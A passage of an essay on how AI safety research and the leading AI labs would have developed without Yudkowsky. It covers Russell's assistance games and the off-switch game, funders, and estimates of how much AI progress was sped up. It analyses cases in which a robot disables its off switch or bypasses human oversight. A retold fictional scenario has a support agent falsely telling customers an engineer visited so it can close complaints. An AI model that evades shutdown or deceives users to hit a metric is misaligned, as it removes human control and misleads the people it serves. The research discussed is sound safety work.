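In the meantime, Russell had come across Yudkowsky's work. The textbook's third edition, published in 2009, describes Yudkowsky's view that designers should make an AI friendly from the start, but recognise that their design may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig therefore knew the work well enough to teach it, but the passage doesn't show how much Russell took from it.

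Russell's public warnings began in 2014. That spring he signed a newspaper article about the dangers of advanced AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Later that year, in an online debate at Edge.org, he complained that critics were ignoring "the more substantial arguments proposed by Omohundro, Bostrom, and others". His contribution, reprinted in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), also makes a point from the mathematics of optimisation. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. For example, a car told only to reach the airport quickly would drive as fast as it could, because its objective doesn't include the passenger's safety.

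Russell was therefore independent of Yudkowsky in asking the question. For part of the answer he drew on Omohundro and Bostrom, as he acknowledged.

### Learning what people want

Russell had also produced, without help from Yudkowsky's circle, a technique that later became central to his work on safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. In 1998 Russell proposed the reverse, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches behaviour and works out what reward that behaviour seems to be aimed at. In the example he gave Quanta Magazine, a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

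Russell and Andrew Ng, then a student at Berkeley, published algorithms in 2000 for inferring a person's rewards from their behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the program needs further assumptions to choose a sensible explanation. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits whatever a person does, since no action is then better than any other.

The purpose of inverse reinforcement learning in those years was to model how people and animals learn, and to teach machines skills that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Russell seems to have been slow to apply the idea to the control of advanced AI. GiveWell's notes from February 2014 discuss at some length how one might give a machine acceptable values, and call child-rearing the only readily available model, but do not mention inverse reinforcement learning. The notes are a summary, so he may have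 brought it up, but he did not present it in public as one answer to the problem until 2015.

The technique also needed changes, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's doctoral students, gave two reasons in an interview with Filan (2021). A robot that adopted the goals it inferred from someone's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, when it should make the coffee for the person. The standard method also assumes that people do not know the robot is watching, but someone who knew would probably act differently to teach it.

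In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, therefore described the situation as a game with two players. Both want what is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is. Researchers call games of this kind assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind them:

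1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* applies these principles to the machine in the previous section that resists being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot considering an action. It can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that a human can switch it off.

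Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which value is correct and will stop the action if it is harmful.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

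Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss that the human prevents (0.2 × 20). The robot is trying to do what is good for the human, and the human knows more about that, so it leaves the switch alone without needing a separate rule telling it to obey.

This result depends on the human's knowledge. If the switch went off at random one time in five, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Omohundro's machine has the same reason to disable its switch, because it treats being switched off as an obstacle that carries no information about its goal.

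Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compared this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

### When the result fails

The proof assumes that people don't make mistakes, but they do. If the human in the example misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. With an error rate of one in ten, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still better than acting at once. But if the human is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an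 off switch.

The problem gets worse as the robot becomes more confident. If the human errs one time in ten, a robot that is more than about 95% sure its action is good prefers to act at once. A robot that is completely sure has no reason to listen to anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

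Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. They have to give it roughly the right amount of uncertainty, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gets harder as the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result can also fail when the human is perfectly rational. If asking takes time or effort worth more than 4, the robot in the example should act without asking. If it can learn about human preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and then decide for itself.

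The robot may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, gives the example of an assistant helping someone delete files. The computer runs either an old or a new version of its operating system, and the available code works on only one of them. The human knows which version the computer runs, the assistant knows which version the code works on, and all four combinations are equally likely.

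| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should stop the code on the old version, where it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on the new one, where it is worth +2. This plan averages 1 over all four cases. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code. That plan averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so the best assistant bypasses a rational human half the time.

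The difficulty disappears if either the human or the assistant can tell the other everything they have observed. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or allowing the two limited communication, can make the assistant defer less. This matters for advanced AI, which may know a great deal that people don't.

All these results also assume that the robot is trying to satisfy human preferences, and they do not show how to train a system to have that aim. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that building today's AI systems as assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because their methods of tracking uncertainty were not good enough. He saw the games mainly as a tool for analysing the problem.

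### Contact with Yudkowsky's institute

The off-switch paper took up a problem that MIRI had already worked on. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The designers of Omohundro's machine faced a similar difficulty.

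The Berkeley group described its model as "similar in spirit" to MIRI's, but reached a different solution by making the machine uncertain about its goal. MIRI took an interest in the result and put the slides of Hadfield-Menell's talk, *The Off Switch*, on its website. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised the theorem to other kinds of human error. It grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings that MIRI supported.

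Russell's group could probably have found the theorem without MIRI. It combines a standard result about the value of information with Russell's earlier idea of learning goals from behaviour, and the paper takes the problem from Turing and Omohundro as well as MIRI. The more important question is whether he would have had the colleagues, money and encouragement to work on it by 2016.

### What Russell told GiveWell in 2014

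Russell spoke with GiveWell some months before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so the conversation shows what a leading academic thought of AI risks before the book made the subject widely known. He told Alexander Berger of GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, that there was little research on these risks.

Russell gave several reasons for his colleagues' reluctance. For years the danger had been a subject for science fiction and a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some researchers took any talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most were also busy with more immediate problems.

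But Russell thought the key obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously. He suggested that about a dozen of them go on a retreat for a week or two to create one. Publishing the framework and getting some useful results would then take a few years. He thought government science agencies might fund a full programme after that, but were unlikely to do so before.

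Russell's remark about the fringe suggests that Yudkowsky's circle may have delayed academic work on safety. A young computer scientist who took up the subject risked being associated with people whom senior colleagues did not respect. Russell did not name anyone, though, and he also blamed science fiction. In the narrow scenario, *The Terminator* and Ray Kurzweil would still be around. Russell's workshop had also met with little interest before the Singularity Institute existed. So Yudkowsky may have made an already reluctant profession more reluctant.

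The notes are also evidence that universities were not about to start the field on their own. Researchers needed a framework to get money, but developing one took money and time. Russell was better placed than almost anyone to solve this problem, yet nineteen years after his textbook appeared he was still describing the first step as something that might happen. He told GiveWell that the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier because AI was now advancing quickly.

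### Jaan Tallinn and the organisations around Russell

Less than a year later, Russell had a much larger meeting than he had suggested, and research funding soon followed. He owed both partly to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype.

Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how Tallinn became involved. In 2007, after selling his Skype shares and unsure what to do next, he came across an early essay by Yudkowsky called "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings and put them in order on his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He then met Yudkowsky at a café in California, where they talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 in total, and Bostrom's institute more than $310,000.

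Tallinn has confirmed Yudkowsky's influence. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), he named recursive self-improvement as the idea that persuaded him most. He knew it went back to Good, but he had read about it in Yudkowsky's blog posts. He also said he had lent his reputation to arguments that he thought were true but that people would not take seriously without a respected name attached.

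This worked on Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher. Tallinn says Price had heard the arguments many times, but began to take them seriously because a practical man from the software industry did. The Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* traces the idea for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to a conversation the two men had in a taxi. They founded the centre in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn contributed close to $200,000. Russell was on its advisory board by the time he spoke to GiveWell.

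Russell's remark about the fringe suggests that the source of the arguments put academics off, and Price's reaction is better evidence of this. But Price's reaction also shows how the ideas overcame this obstacle, since the person who made them respectable had learned them from Yudkowsky.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (CSER, *Jaan Tallinn*). Volunteers ran it under Tegmark, an MIT professor. In January 2015 it held a meeting in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence, and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell drafted the letter and signed it first.

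Thousands of others signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (whose later views Russell influenced), the founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. An accompanying list of research priorities named MIRI's work as something researchers could extend or criticise. The letter was mild enough that people could sign it without being worried about superintelligence, and GiveWell could not tell how many signatories thought losing control of AI was a problem worth studying. But the letter made the subject much safer for academics to discuss.

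Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. About 300 groups applied, asking for roughly $100 million in all. This is strong evidence that many academics would work on safety once someone offered funding, even if some were relabelling work they already wanted to do. The grants also covered subjects such as legal liability and the effects of AI on jobs.

In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges support from the centre, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the National Science Foundation, a government agency. Open Philanthropy began at GiveWell, which had studied AI safety for years and in its 2015 review credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with being the first, as far as it knew, to make some of the arguments it found plausible.

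The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of these depended on Tallinn, and what would have happened in the narrow scenario.

| | Tallinn's part | Without Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge centre, 2012 | Co-founder and first donor | Probably absent, or several years later |
| Future of Life Institute, 2014 | Co-founder | Possible under Tegmark, but later |
| Puerto Rico meeting and open letter, 2015 | Through the institute | Later and smaller |
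| Musk's $10 million, 2015 | Through the institute | Likely in some form if Bostrom still wrote his book |
| Berkeley centre, 2016 | Indirect, through the institute's grants | Likely, but later and with less money |

Tallinn might have found the subject another way. He was rich, looking for a purpose and used to thinking about programs that go wrong, and Bostrom was already writing about superintelligence. But Tallinn's interest became a mission only after a year of reading, and in 2007 only Yudkowsky had written that much on the subject for someone like him.

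### When a Russell-led field would have begun

We can start from Russell's own timetable. If rapid progress in AI had still drawn him to the subject in about 2013, and he had held his retreat in 2015 or 2016, a few years of work would have produced a framework by about 2018. Government programmes could have followed between 2019 and 2021. This is consistent with his group's actual pace, since the off-switch paper appeared less than two years after the Puerto Rico meeting, when money and colleagues were already available.

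Such a field would have met the four conditions in about 2020, roughly five years later than the real one. If Bostrom had still published his book and Musk had still made a large gift in response, private money could have replaced the government's and brought the date forward to 2017 or 2018. Russell alone had perhaps a one in ten chance of starting a field by 2015 and a three in five chance by 2020. His chances rose mainly because AI was improving so fast, which would have made it easier for him to find colleagues.

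Researchers would have had to justify AI safety in the terms of ordinary computer science. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that part of the motivation for the group's first paper on cooperative learning could not have passed peer review in 2015. Russell had many problems that reviewers could accept. In an interview with Woodson (2020), he pointed out that programs for labelling images usually treat all mistakes as equally bad, although labelling a person as a gorilla, as Google's software once did, is far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. With about 20,000 categories there are some 400 million possible mistakes, and nobody has written down how bad each one is. A program designed to account for that uncertainty could leave some images unlabelled or request guidance.

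Russell might also have spent much of his influence on a different danger. In 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed him about autonomous weapons, and he became a leading advocate of banning them. He told Woodson that he deliberately kept this issue separate from the problem of losing control of AI, since such weapons could kill huge numbers of people without being very intelligent. By then, he and other researchers had spent years unsuccessfully asking AAAI to take a position on the weapons, even though its charter commits it to the beneficial use of AI.

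## DeepMind, OpenAI and the pace of AI progress

Russell's chances of starting a field rise after 2015 mainly because AI was improving so quickly. This supports the case that the field would have emerged without Yudkowsky only if AI would have improved about as fast without him. But he contributed to the money or the motives behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. If he sped up AI, a world without him would have fewer people working on the danger but more time before it arrives.

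### DeepMind and its first investor

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build AGI, which few investors would fund. That year Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, telling him that they were some of the smartest people in AI and were starting an ambitious company. Hassabis then explained his plan to build powerful AI using recent findings about the brain. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, according to a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky that DT Next reprinted. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky played a role in the introduction.

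Anyone who knew both Thiel and DeepMind's founders could have introduced them. Thiel's interest in AI is harder to explain without Yudkowsky, because Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute since the winter of 2005–06. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes Yudkowsky as a major influence on Thiel's early AI investments. Jaan Tallinn, the most obvious alternative investor, had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's essays. His fund invested in DeepMind only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Without Yudkowsky, several of DeepMind's most likely backers would therefore have been less likely to invest.

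Hassabis would still have wanted to build AGI, and he would probably have found some money. Google started its own neural-network team in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, so within a few years at least one large company was willing to pay for this kind of research. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started smaller and a year or two later, or its founders might have gone to work for Google. There is perhaps a 60% chance that something like DeepMind would have existed by 2012.

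Legg was the founder most worried about AI. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. He has said that a Ray Kurzweil book he read in about 2001 led him to expect human-level AI. But around that time he also worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had known Yudkowsky since Yudkowsky's teens. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

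Legg could therefore have got his ambition from Kurzweil and at least some of his worry from Yudkowsky. If so, removing Yudkowsky would change DeepMind's attitude to safety more than its wish to build AGI. Without him, DeepMind might have had less money and moved more slowly, but also been less careful.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015, partly as a reaction to DeepMind. Elon Musk had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Google had just bought DeepMind, and Musk did not want a single company to control AGI. He and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded OpenAI with several researchers to provide an alternative.

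Musk's motive for co-founding OpenAI depended only partly on Yudkowsky. Bostrom would probably still have written a book about superintelligence, though one to four years later. Musk had also invested in DeepMind and knew Hassabis, so he could have started to worry about AI without reading anything. But if DeepMind had been smaller, or Google had not bought it, he would have had less to react to.

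Altman has given Yudkowsky more direct credit. In a February 2023 tweet, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Altman is the best witness to his own decision, but he did not explain what Yudkowsky had contributed. He also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and would presumably not welcome credit for it.

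Other people influenced Altman too. Hagey writes that Thiel, who believed technological progress had stagnated, influenced Altman's decision to steer Y Combinator towards difficult technologies, including AI. They also discussed DeepMind's progress. These conversations would have been different if Thiel had never met Yudkowsky or invested in DeepMind, so some of Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI may have come through Thiel.

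Altman found it hard to recruit at first. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), adding that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. A founder has some reason to exaggerate how unpopular his idea was, but Altman's account fits what Russell told GiveWell in 2014 about his colleagues' reluctance to discuss advanced AI.

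Yet Altman did find people, and several of them recommended Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 made neural networks popular. Altman approached him at a conference, and Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had trained in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, and would have been working on neural networks even if Yudkowsky had never written about AI. So OpenAI's researchers were easier to replace than the few rich people willing to pay them to aim at AGI.

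One LessWrong commenter makes a similar point, comparing AGI to the Manhattan Project rather than to an inventor building light bulbs in a basement. A large engineering project needs leaders with a goal and billions of dollars, as well as talented people. The commenter thinks the leaders of the main companies had mostly accepted LessWrong's arguments about AI risk when other researchers still treated AGI as taboo.

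### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. They were closer to the movement around Yudkowsky than DeepMind's founders had been, mostly through effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round.

Amodei's most important contribution to AI progress came before he left OpenAI. The blog post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (henryaj, 2026) retells it from the journalist Karen Hao's account of the company. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and OpenAI had already built a modestly larger version of its language model GPT-2. Amodei wanted to use all the chips to train the next model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some thought a gradual increase would be more scientific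 and predictable. Amodei won the argument, and the resulting model was GPT-3.

According to henryaj, a small group of effective altruists also worked out scaling laws early. These formulas predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. They made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run, because a company could estimate the improvement in advance.

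Other people were close to the same discovery. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that the errors of neural networks fall predictably as the training data grows, so scaling probably would not have stayed hidden for long. But Baidu did not go on to build a model like GPT-3, which suggests that doing so also required someone who believed AGI was possible and was willing to commit a company's computers to pursuing it.

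Anthropic's founders might have started a company even if they hadn't been concerned about safety. Researchers left Google and Meta in the same years to found AI companies, such as Mistral in France, and investors were eager to fund them. But Amodei and his colleagues would have had less reason to leave OpenAI together if a worry about AI hadn't set them apart from it.

Yudkowsky also influenced people further down in these companies. The journalist who wrote the New York Times profile routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who say, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story inspired their choice of career. Without the story, some of them would have become programmers or physicists, and many would have ended up in AI anyway once it paid so well.

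DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic developed one from another, so doubt about whether the first would have existed without Yudkowsky also applies to the other two. Suppose a company like DeepMind had a 60% chance of existing, and a company like OpenAI had a 70% chance of existing by 2017 if DeepMind did, and 35% if it did not. The overall chance of an OpenAI is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 56%. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of splitting off from OpenAI, its overall chance is 28%. These numbers are guesses, but they show why a world without Yudkowsky probably has different leading companies, even though each company had other motives and available funding.

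AI would not necessarily have progressed more slowly with different companies. Google's researchers did not need OpenAI to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

### Manheim's quiet timeline

In "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline", a story published in October 2025, David Manheim tries to imagine the whole history without these companies. He wrote it in response to people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruism for starting the race to build AGI. He thinks these critics take for granted that AI developers would have cared about safety anyway.

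Manheim's counterfactual changes much more than Yudkowsky's career. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never become worried, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction about the distant future. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. This is the wide scenario, but it changes more than that scenario requires, because Hinton became worried long after the early movement.

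The story then runs as follows:

- **Before 2020.** AlexNet still succeeds, but companies are years slower to buy the chips and data centres that large neural networks need. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. They use the methods that DeepMind applied to the game of Go for routing traffic and selling advertisements.
- **2021.** Cloud companies offer their first large language models as a dull technical service. The models are somewhat better than GPT-2, and nobody trains them to behave well, because the vendors regard bad behaviour as the customer's problem.
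- **2025.** Language models spread through back offices. A telephone company's AI agent has the goal of closing as many complaints as possible per minute, and learns to close them by telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, and vendors respond with better monitoring screens.
- **2026.** Companies build models as large as GPT-4 for several million dollars, instead of the hundred million or more that the real one cost. Regulators write narrow rules after particular accidents.
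- **2027–2028.** Companies finally spend billions of dollars on training, with much better hardware than anyone had in 2024. They put the resulting models to work inside their own businesses at once. By the time safety looks urgent, people depend on AI for so many decisions that it may be too late.

In Manheim's story, the largest models reach the computing power of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and that of GPT-4 in 2026. The real models came out in 2022 and 2023, so the story's world is about three years behind ours. By 2028 it has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which AI becomes superhuman around the end of 2027. Developers have used almost none of the extra time to work on safety.

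Manheim says that none of this is evidence. The weakest part is the lack of concern, which he assumes at the start by stopping Hinton and Russell from worrying, so this can't show that nobody would have worried. Even so, a few companies in his story pay for research in 2026 on why AI systems pursue the wrong objective. They do it because a misbehaving model costs them money, but it is still safety research.

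The fast ending also depends on a second change to history, unrelated to anybody's views about AI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, European regulators and a shortage during the pandemic lead to deals that share its technology with Intel, Nvidia and others, which lets manufacturers increase production quickly when demand arrives. Without these deals, the late starters would have to wait longer for their chips.

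### Were the ideas already common?

The main reply to Manheim came from a reader who thinks a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like ours. The reader guesses that by 2025 AI would be six months to a year behind, with different people and companies in the lead, less attention to the possibility of doom, and less work on alignment.

The argument is that technical people had already absorbed the idea of powerful AI from many sources. Philosophy teachers discussed thinking machines with first-year students. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 was a major public event, and Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had published predictions of when computers would overtake people. Once neural networks began to improve, somebody would naturally try to make them beat people at Go or hold a better conversation. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions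 sped things up slightly, because many founders and investors were looking for one another at the time and would have found other partners.

Manheim answered that people who argue this way don't take counterfactuals seriously, because they assume technology develops along a fixed path. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals, would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. He wrote that other technologies had stalled when nobody was excited about them, citing nuclear power and the slow progress of solar power in the 1970s and 1980s.

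He put most weight on founder effects, the lasting influence of the people who start an organisation. Companies whose founders cared about safety still behave very differently from those whose founders did not, and he saw no reason to expect engineers to pay attention to risk by default. Engineers might well have discovered that models give better answers after writing out their reasoning. But they would have treated this as a useful trick and fixed the models' mistakes one at a time, without asking whether the models had goals.

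The reader is mostly right that the idea of powerful AI was common, but Altman's trouble in 2014 shows that it was not respectable. To spend large sums on an idea, a company needs the idea to be respectable or needs a very unusual investor. This suggests a delay of more than six months without Yudkowsky. But the success of neural networks was making AGI more respectable every year, whatever Yudkowsky did, so the delay could hardly have lasted for decades.

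Solar power is also a weaker comparison than it looks. Solar panels became cheap mainly because people bought them, whereas the chips that run neural networks became cheap largely because of demand for video games, which would have continued even if nobody had heard of AGI.

Manheim's argument about founder effects is stronger for AI safety than for the pace of AI progress. His critic accepts that there would have been less alignment work without Yudkowsky, so they disagree mainly about how much less.

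### Estimates of the speed-up

In early 2023, people inside the movement were already arguing about its effect on AI progress. Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, had decided to close an office the team ran in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he explained that he no longer trusted the movement enough to help it grow, partly because it had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He felt that the movement had had a "quite large" effect on when AGI would arrive, and said he would feel better about a world without any of the three companies, though he was very uncertain.

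A commenter asked him whether "quite large" meant more than a decade, and several people gave their own figures. The table lists these alongside the figures from 2025.

| Source of the estimate | Who is missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim's critic, 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | Six months to a year by 2025 |
| Manheim's story, 2025 | Everyone who took AGI seriously | About three years by 2025, mostly gone by 2028 |
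| The commenter who questioned Habryka, 2023 | The movement around LessWrong | Under four years, even if the movement gave AGI research a ten-year head start |
| A commenter "very angry" about the speed-up, 2023 | The same | About five years on average |
| Habryka, 2023 | The same | A 3% chance of more than ten years |

A member of the LessWrong team had expected guesses of ten to forty years and was surprised that anyone put the figure as low as five. This person would not have given up LessWrong's whole history, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five more years. A commenter replied that, unless hardware stopped improving, computing would become so cheap that somebody would try today's methods within a decade. Another commenter listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Hassabis.

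The commenter who questioned Habryka gave the most detailed reasons for an estimate, mostly about how fast computers improve, while the others explained their numbers briefly or not at all. All of them belonged to the movement or followed it closely, so they may overestimate its importance, even when they regret its influence. But an outsider would be less likely to know who had introduced whom.

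Habryka noticed that people worried about AGI were responsible for a very large part of the progress towards it, which suggested to him that the movement had made a real difference. Another explanation, which he thought somewhat less likely, is that the movement attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas. In that case, many of them would have ended up at the frontier of AI anyway, perhaps without worrying about AGI.

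None of these estimates is for the effect of removing Yudkowsky alone. In the narrow scenario, Bostrom still writes about superintelligence, Hassabis still wants to build AGI, and Musk still has money to spend on it. It seems reasonable to guess that AI progress would have been six months to two years behind by 2025. That is a longer delay than Manheim's critic allowed for a bigger change, because Altman's and Russell's accounts suggest that AGI was less respectable in 2014 than the critic assumed.

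### How unused hardware shortens a delay

The estimates are much shorter than the head start because computers keep improving even when nobody is trying to build AGI. Developers who start late can immediately use the cheap computing power that has become available, which people in AI safety call a hardware overhang.

Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. After ten years, a dollar buys 2⁵ = 32 times as much. A training run that would have cost $100 million at the start then costs about $3 million. Far more companies can afford it, and the richest can go straight to training models that nobody could have paid for ten years earlier.

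How much time this saves depends on what was holding developers back. Late starters can skip the wait if it was for computing power, but a faster computer would help much less if developers were waiting for ideas that each depended on the one before. The table uses invented dates. In the real world, developers start in 2010 and reach a certain level of AI in 2025, and in the alternative world they start in 2020.

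| What held up progress in the real world | Time the late starters need | They arrive in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a sequence of ideas | 15 years | 2035 | 10 years |
| Ideas and computing power about equally | 10 years | 2030 | 5 years |
| Mostly computing power | 6 years | 2026 | 1 year |

The commenter who questioned Habryka thought computing power had mattered most. Many designs might perform about as well as the transformer, and researchers had found much of what works by trying things out on better hardware. On this view, the movement mainly changed when AGI research began, and would shift its end date by less than four years, enough time for one or two more generations of chips.

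The commenter also expected chips to keep improving without AI companies, because gamers would still want them. Graphics cards would be much like the real ones, but with fewer of the circuits that speed up neural networks. They would also become cheap enough for hobbyists to experiment with, as the commenter had done before moving to safety research, and eventually a hobbyist would get a striking result and take it to investors.

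The missing circuits matter because AI companies have paid for part of the recent progress in chips. If computing power per dollar doubled only every three years without them, it would grow about 10-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and the late starters' run would cost $10 million instead of $3 million. The overhang would be smaller than in Manheim's story, and the delay would last longer.

One way an overhang is bad for safety is that progress is slow at first and then very fast, which leaves less time between the first alarming systems and the really dangerous ones. Anyone who becomes worried because of what AI can already do, as most AI researchers did, would have fewer years to act. An early delay is therefore worth less than the same number of years added at the end, when researchers have powerful systems to study and know what they are looking for.

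### Whether it was worse to be right

If the movement brought AGI closer, its members may have done harm by being right about AI. Alexander Berger, who became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised this in an interview before ChatGPT appeared. He cited the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse this view, but he thought effective altruists had hardly grappled with the possibility.

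The blogger henryaj goes further, arguing that people who were worried about AI took important jobs at the companies building it, worked out how to scale it, and helped develop RLHF, a training technique that made chatbots useful enough to sell. henryaj compares them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard first kept his findings quiet and urged his colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he believed Germany was building one.

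henryaj argues that AI had no rival comparable to Germany at that stage, since it is not obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models or wanted to. The movement should perhaps have tried Szilard's first plan before his second. American companies have since justified moving quickly by saying they need to stay ahead of China, and a Chinese lab has now released a model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best at a fraction of the price. henryaj thinks the American companies may have started this race themselves.

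The comparison is imperfect because Szilard could hope to keep a secret that only a few physicists understood, whereas Yudkowsky's basic warning, that machines might become far more intelligent than people, was in bestselling books by 2000. He could have refused to introduce Hassabis to Thiel, but he could hardly have warned people about powerful AI without telling them it might be possible. Habryka made a similar complaint when he wrote that talk of alignment had made people excited about AGI rather than more cautious.

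The scaling results would have been easier to keep secret, because only a few people had them at first. But they came around 2020, from people who had learned about AI risk in many different ways, so it is hard to hold Yudkowsky responsible for Amodei's use of Microsoft's computer.

Others in the movement think the exchange was worth it. One LessWrong commenter had expected AGI to come from finance, or from a company such as Google or Facebook with no interest in the danger, and considers it a clear improvement that DeepMind and OpenAI lead instead. The commenter who expected a delay of under four years also found it hard to call the result a bad deal, since several leading companies at least claim to care about the problem. Whether they were right depends on how much that concern changes what the companies do when acting on it is expensive, and Habryka had little confidence in it.

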